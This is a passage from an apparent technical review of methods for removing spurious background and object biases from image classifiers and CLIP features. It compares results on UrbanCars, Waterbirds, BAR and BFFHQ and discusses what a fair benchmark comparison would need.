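| Locate-Then-Correct | group labels | class and group, for sample images | nothing |
| Pair-based map | similarity of images from different classes | class | one matrix |

The table leaves out labels that serve only to choose settings. Just Train Twice and Project-Probe-Aggregate both use group labels for that purpose.

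A language model can guess associations that are common in the world, such as trucks on country roads. Mertia and colleagues point out that it has little basis for guessing cues that come from how a dataset was built. In UrbanCars, for example, researchers pasted an object beside each car.

### Looking for the bias in a model's mistakes

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes a way to get better guesses, which starts from the trained model's own errors:

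1. Compare images that the model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies correctly and most confidently.
2. Caption both sets automatically, and have a language model turn the differences into guesses such as "water background".
3. Edit images to change the suspected feature but not the class. Keep a guess if the edits move the model's scores more than comparable irrelevant edits do.
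4. Retrain the model on the edited images.

On UrbanCars, this procedure identified both the background and the object as biases. It raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 20.0% to 94.1% with the benchmark's own tools for swapping them, and to 72.0% with edits from an image generator, which is what most users would have. On CelebA, generated edits did not help (42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training). Naming the bias was easier than producing images without it, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background across the datasets where Alavi could check.

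### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test how a method performs when it uses information about only one of two biases. They trained a ResNet-50 using group DRO with labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many points accuracy falls below the average for ordinary images when each cue is misleading.

| Labels given to group DRO | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
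|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for one cue, the model relied less on that cue but more than twice as much on the other. Three other methods that use group labels followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole problem.

Methods that infer the groups can also reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on another. During ordinary training, the network learned to use the background first. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when its first model trained for one pass, and did the reverse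 when it trained for two.

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each cue has a fixed strength $s$. The margin for an image is

$$M = s_{\text{car}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j ,$$

where the sums cover only the cues that nobody has corrected. The prediction is right if $M$ is positive. Suppose, for example, that the car has strength 2, the background 2 and the object 2.5. If only the object misleads, the margin is 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. Correcting the background removes its help, and the margin becomes −0.5, so the prediction is now wrong. If both cues mislead, the same correction raises the margin from −2.5 to −0.5.

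In this model, a correction can lower accuracy for some groups but never for the worst one, because every uncorrected cue is already misleading there. The drop shrinks in every row of the table's last column, as the model predicts. Alavi found the same pattern in an experiment that added a misleading watermark to images of real birds. Correcting only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

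### Corrected CLIP features on UrbanCars

Mertia and colleagues found that several corrections lowered even worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. They froze CLIP ViT-L/14, applied each correction, and classified the images both by the usual comparison with prompts and with a linear classifier. They fitted the classifier to the corrected embeddings of the UrbanCars training images, using their class labels.

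The comparison included FairerCLIP, which learns to remap the embeddings so they depend less on a named attribute. In the table, "joint" is the accuracy of the worse-performing class on images where both cues mislead. All figures are percentages.

| Correction | Prompts, overall | Prompts, joint | Linear, overall | Linear, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.00 | 0.00 | 81.18 | 38.71 |
| RoboShot | 51.81 | 0.00 | 72.40 | 8.06 |
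| PRISM-mini | 53.63 | 6.45 | 73.79 | 11.29 |
| PRISM-mini, true biases named | 55.65 | 9.68 | 76.61 | 20.97 |
| PRISM | 53.43 | 1.61 | 61.49 | 3.23 |
| PRISM, true biases named | 59.48 | 30.65 | 67.94 | 17.74 |
| FairerCLIP | 81.25 | 58.06 | 50.81 | 8.06 |
| SEM | 78.63 | 61.29 | – | – |
| Pair-based map | 89.78 | 81.18 | 90.59 | 81.18 |

SEM changes only the text embeddings, so it has no effect on a linear classifier trained on images.

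A linear classifier on untouched features got 38.71% of the joint group right. The same kind of classifier got between 3% and 11% right on features corrected by RoboShot, PRISM-mini or PRISM. These scores are multiples of 1/62, so the group probably has 62 images. That would mean PRISM lowered the number of correct answers from 24 to 2, which is too large a drop to be due to chance.

Mertia and colleagues then checked whether the language model had guessed the wrong biases. They replaced its output with descriptions covering all eight combinations of car, background and object. With a linear classifier, this raised PRISM's score from 3.23% to 17.74%. Wrong guesses were therefore only part of the problem, since the unmodified features still scored more than twice as high.

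They attribute the rest to overlap between the two biases. They found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between a text direction for the background and one for the object. Removing one of these directions leaves the other with $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}\approx 81\%$ of its length, and the classifier can shift to relying on what remains.

This can explain why correcting a single bias fails, but not why correction failed when both biases were known. PRISM-mini's projection completely removes all the named directions, however much they overlap, yet it reached only 20.97% with both true biases named. A shift from one cue to the other should also have raised accuracy on some images, but PRISM with the true biases lowered it from 68.6% to 49.2% on images with a misleading background and from 65.3% to 45.2% on those with a misleading object.

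A more likely cause, which Mertia and colleagues also mention, is that the projection removes information about the car. The text directions may also miss part of the bias in the images. The linear classifier then learns from skewed data in which the remaining traces of the background still predict the class, while the competing information about the car is weaker. We would expect this kind of failure from Gonen and Goldberg's objection to linear removal.

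### A correction learned from confusable pairs

The pair-based map starts from the observation that changing the background lowers the similarity between CLIP's frozen image embeddings almost as much as changing the class, here the kind of car. Two images of the same class on the same type of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average was 0.589 when only the background differed and 0.584 when only the class differed.

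Pairs of images from different classes should therefore be most similar when they share a misleading cue. Mertia and colleagues checked this on the 16 million such pairs in the training set. They found that 18.1% of all these pairs shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

The method uses these pairs without knowing what they share:

1. Collect the set $\mathcal P$ of pairs from different classes whose similarity is above a threshold.
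2. Collect a set $\mathcal Q$ of pairs from the same class whose similarity is below another threshold.
3. Learn a matrix $W$ that pushes the pairs in $\mathcal P$ apart and pulls the pairs in $\mathcal Q$ together.
4. Multiply every image embedding by $W$, then classify with prompts or a new linear layer.

With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}).$$

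The margins $m_{\text{push}}$ and $m_{\text{pull}}$ stop training from moving a pair once it is far enough apart or close enough together. $W$ starts as the identity matrix and has about 590,000 entries, compared with roughly 300 million weights in the encoder.

The joint group reached 81.18% with either way of classifying, and overall accuracy also rose. In a single run where the full method scored 83.87%, training with only the $\mathcal P$ part of the loss gave 48.39%, and training with only the $\mathcal Q$ part gave 6.45%.

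The method doesn't require anyone to name the bias, but it does require some training images from different classes to share the biased feature. If every urban car in the training set had an urban background and every country car a country one, no pair from different classes would share a background, and the method would have nothing to learn from. It may also work less well when the classes themselves look alike, since the most similar photographs of two gull species might be similar because of the gulls rather than their backgrounds.

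### Results with a single bias

Mertia and colleagues also tested BAR, BFFHQ and Waterbirds, which have one bias each. In BAR, the model must recognise one of six actions, and each action usually takes place in a particular setting. In BFFHQ, it must judge age from a face, and age is correlated with a demographic feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for training sets in which 1% of the images in BAR, 0.5% in BFFHQ and 5% in Waterbirds go against the bias.

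| Correction | BAR, prompts | BAR, linear | BFFHQ, prompts | BFFHQ, linear | Waterbirds, prompts | Waterbirds, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 70.42 | 37.60 | 78.00 | 39.60 | 73.67 |
| RoboShot | 0.00 | 54.90 | 2.80 | 56.00 | 41.90 | 63.60 |
| PRISM | 76.06 | 81.69 | 87.60 | 83.20 | 67.91 | 64.79 |
| Pair-based map | 87.79 | 83.10 | 88.00 | 84.00 | 81.95 | 80.01 |

RoboShot greatly reduced accuracy on two of the three datasets. With prompts on BAR, it lowered overall accuracy from 96.5% to 24.1%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six actions. Adila and colleagues found improvements in most of their own tests, so the result may depend on the directions that the language model proposed for these classes. But a user with no labelled images could not detect such a drop.

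PRISM improved five of the six scores, which suggests that its failure on UrbanCars is related to the second bias or to the object being artificial. The pair-based map did best in every column, though it beat PRISM by less than a point on BFFHQ.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Mertia and colleagues used the same encoder for every method within each benchmark, tuned the rival methods, and kept prompts and linear classifiers separate. Their most striking result is that a linear classifier beats RoboShot and PRISM on UrbanCars, but that classifier was trained on labelled UrbanCars images, so it is not out-of-the-box use. Without those labels, the alternative to a correction is uncorrected CLIP with prompts, and no correction in the table worsened CLIP's joint score. The claim that debiasing is worse than doing nothing therefore holds on UrbanCars only for someone who has labels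 and trains a classifier.

Such a user has better options than RoboShot. A fair comparison for the pair-based map would be with other methods that learn from class labels on frozen features, such as Project-Probe-Aggregate and contrastive adapters, but the study includes neither. Both scored about 87% on Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-L/14 in tests by Zhu and colleagues, while the map scored 80% to 82% with a higher-resolution version of the same encoder.

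The prompts matter just as much. Uncorrected CLIP scored 50% overall, which is chance for two equally common classes. On images with an unusual object, it recognised only 13.7% of one class, although half of those images had the usual background. It evidently gave nearly every car the same label, so its score is a poor measure of how well CLIP can recognise cars. Sarridis and colleagues used prompts that named types of car and measured an average worst-group accuracy of 48.7% for models trained on OpenAI's data. Their best model reached 86.4% with no labels or correction, more than the pair-based map achieved with both.

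Switching to a different encoder can also help nearly as much as correcting the original one. A linear classifier on features from DINOv3, a newer model trained on images alone, reached 80.65% accuracy on the joint group without correction. The pair-based map raised this to 83.87%, or two more images classified correctly.

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, even for a method described as not using them. In their UrbanCars experiments, Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, even for ordinary training. Mertia and colleagues used validation images to choose two thresholds and two margins for each dataset, but they do not state whether they looked at overall or worst-group accuracy. If they used worst-group accuracy, their method needs bias labels, though only for tuning.

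Differences in set-up can affect results more than the choice of method does. The results of Li and colleagues imply that Deep Feature Reweighting, used on UrbanCars with a ResNet-50 and labels for both cues, has an accuracy of 44.5% where both cues are misleading. Alavi reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% for the same method and type of network.

A fair test would therefore give each method the same encoder, prompts, labelled images and tuning data, and the same knowledge of the bias. Naming the true biases raised PRISM's joint score with prompts by 29 points, so a method whose user knows the bias has a large advantage over one whose user has to guess.

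*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tuned all methods equally, searching for the best settings for each one separately on seven datasets. This took over 10,000 hours on data-centre GPUs. Many debiasing methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. On Waterbirds, FairerCLIP scored 73.5% on its worse background, compared with 74.5% for plain CLIP. Mertia and colleagues, in contrast, found that FairerCLIP nearly doubled worst-group accuracy with prompts, from 39.6% to 77.4%.

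Part of this conflict comes from how Tan, Hu and Zhang measure accuracy. They compute it for each background over both kinds of bird together, so good results on the many landbirds can hide errors on waterbirds. They also report a score that compares the backgrounds separately for each kind of bird, where 100 means no difference between backgrounds. Deep Feature Reweighting raised that score from 66.5 to 97.8, while accuracy on the worse background rose only from 84.2% to 89.1%.
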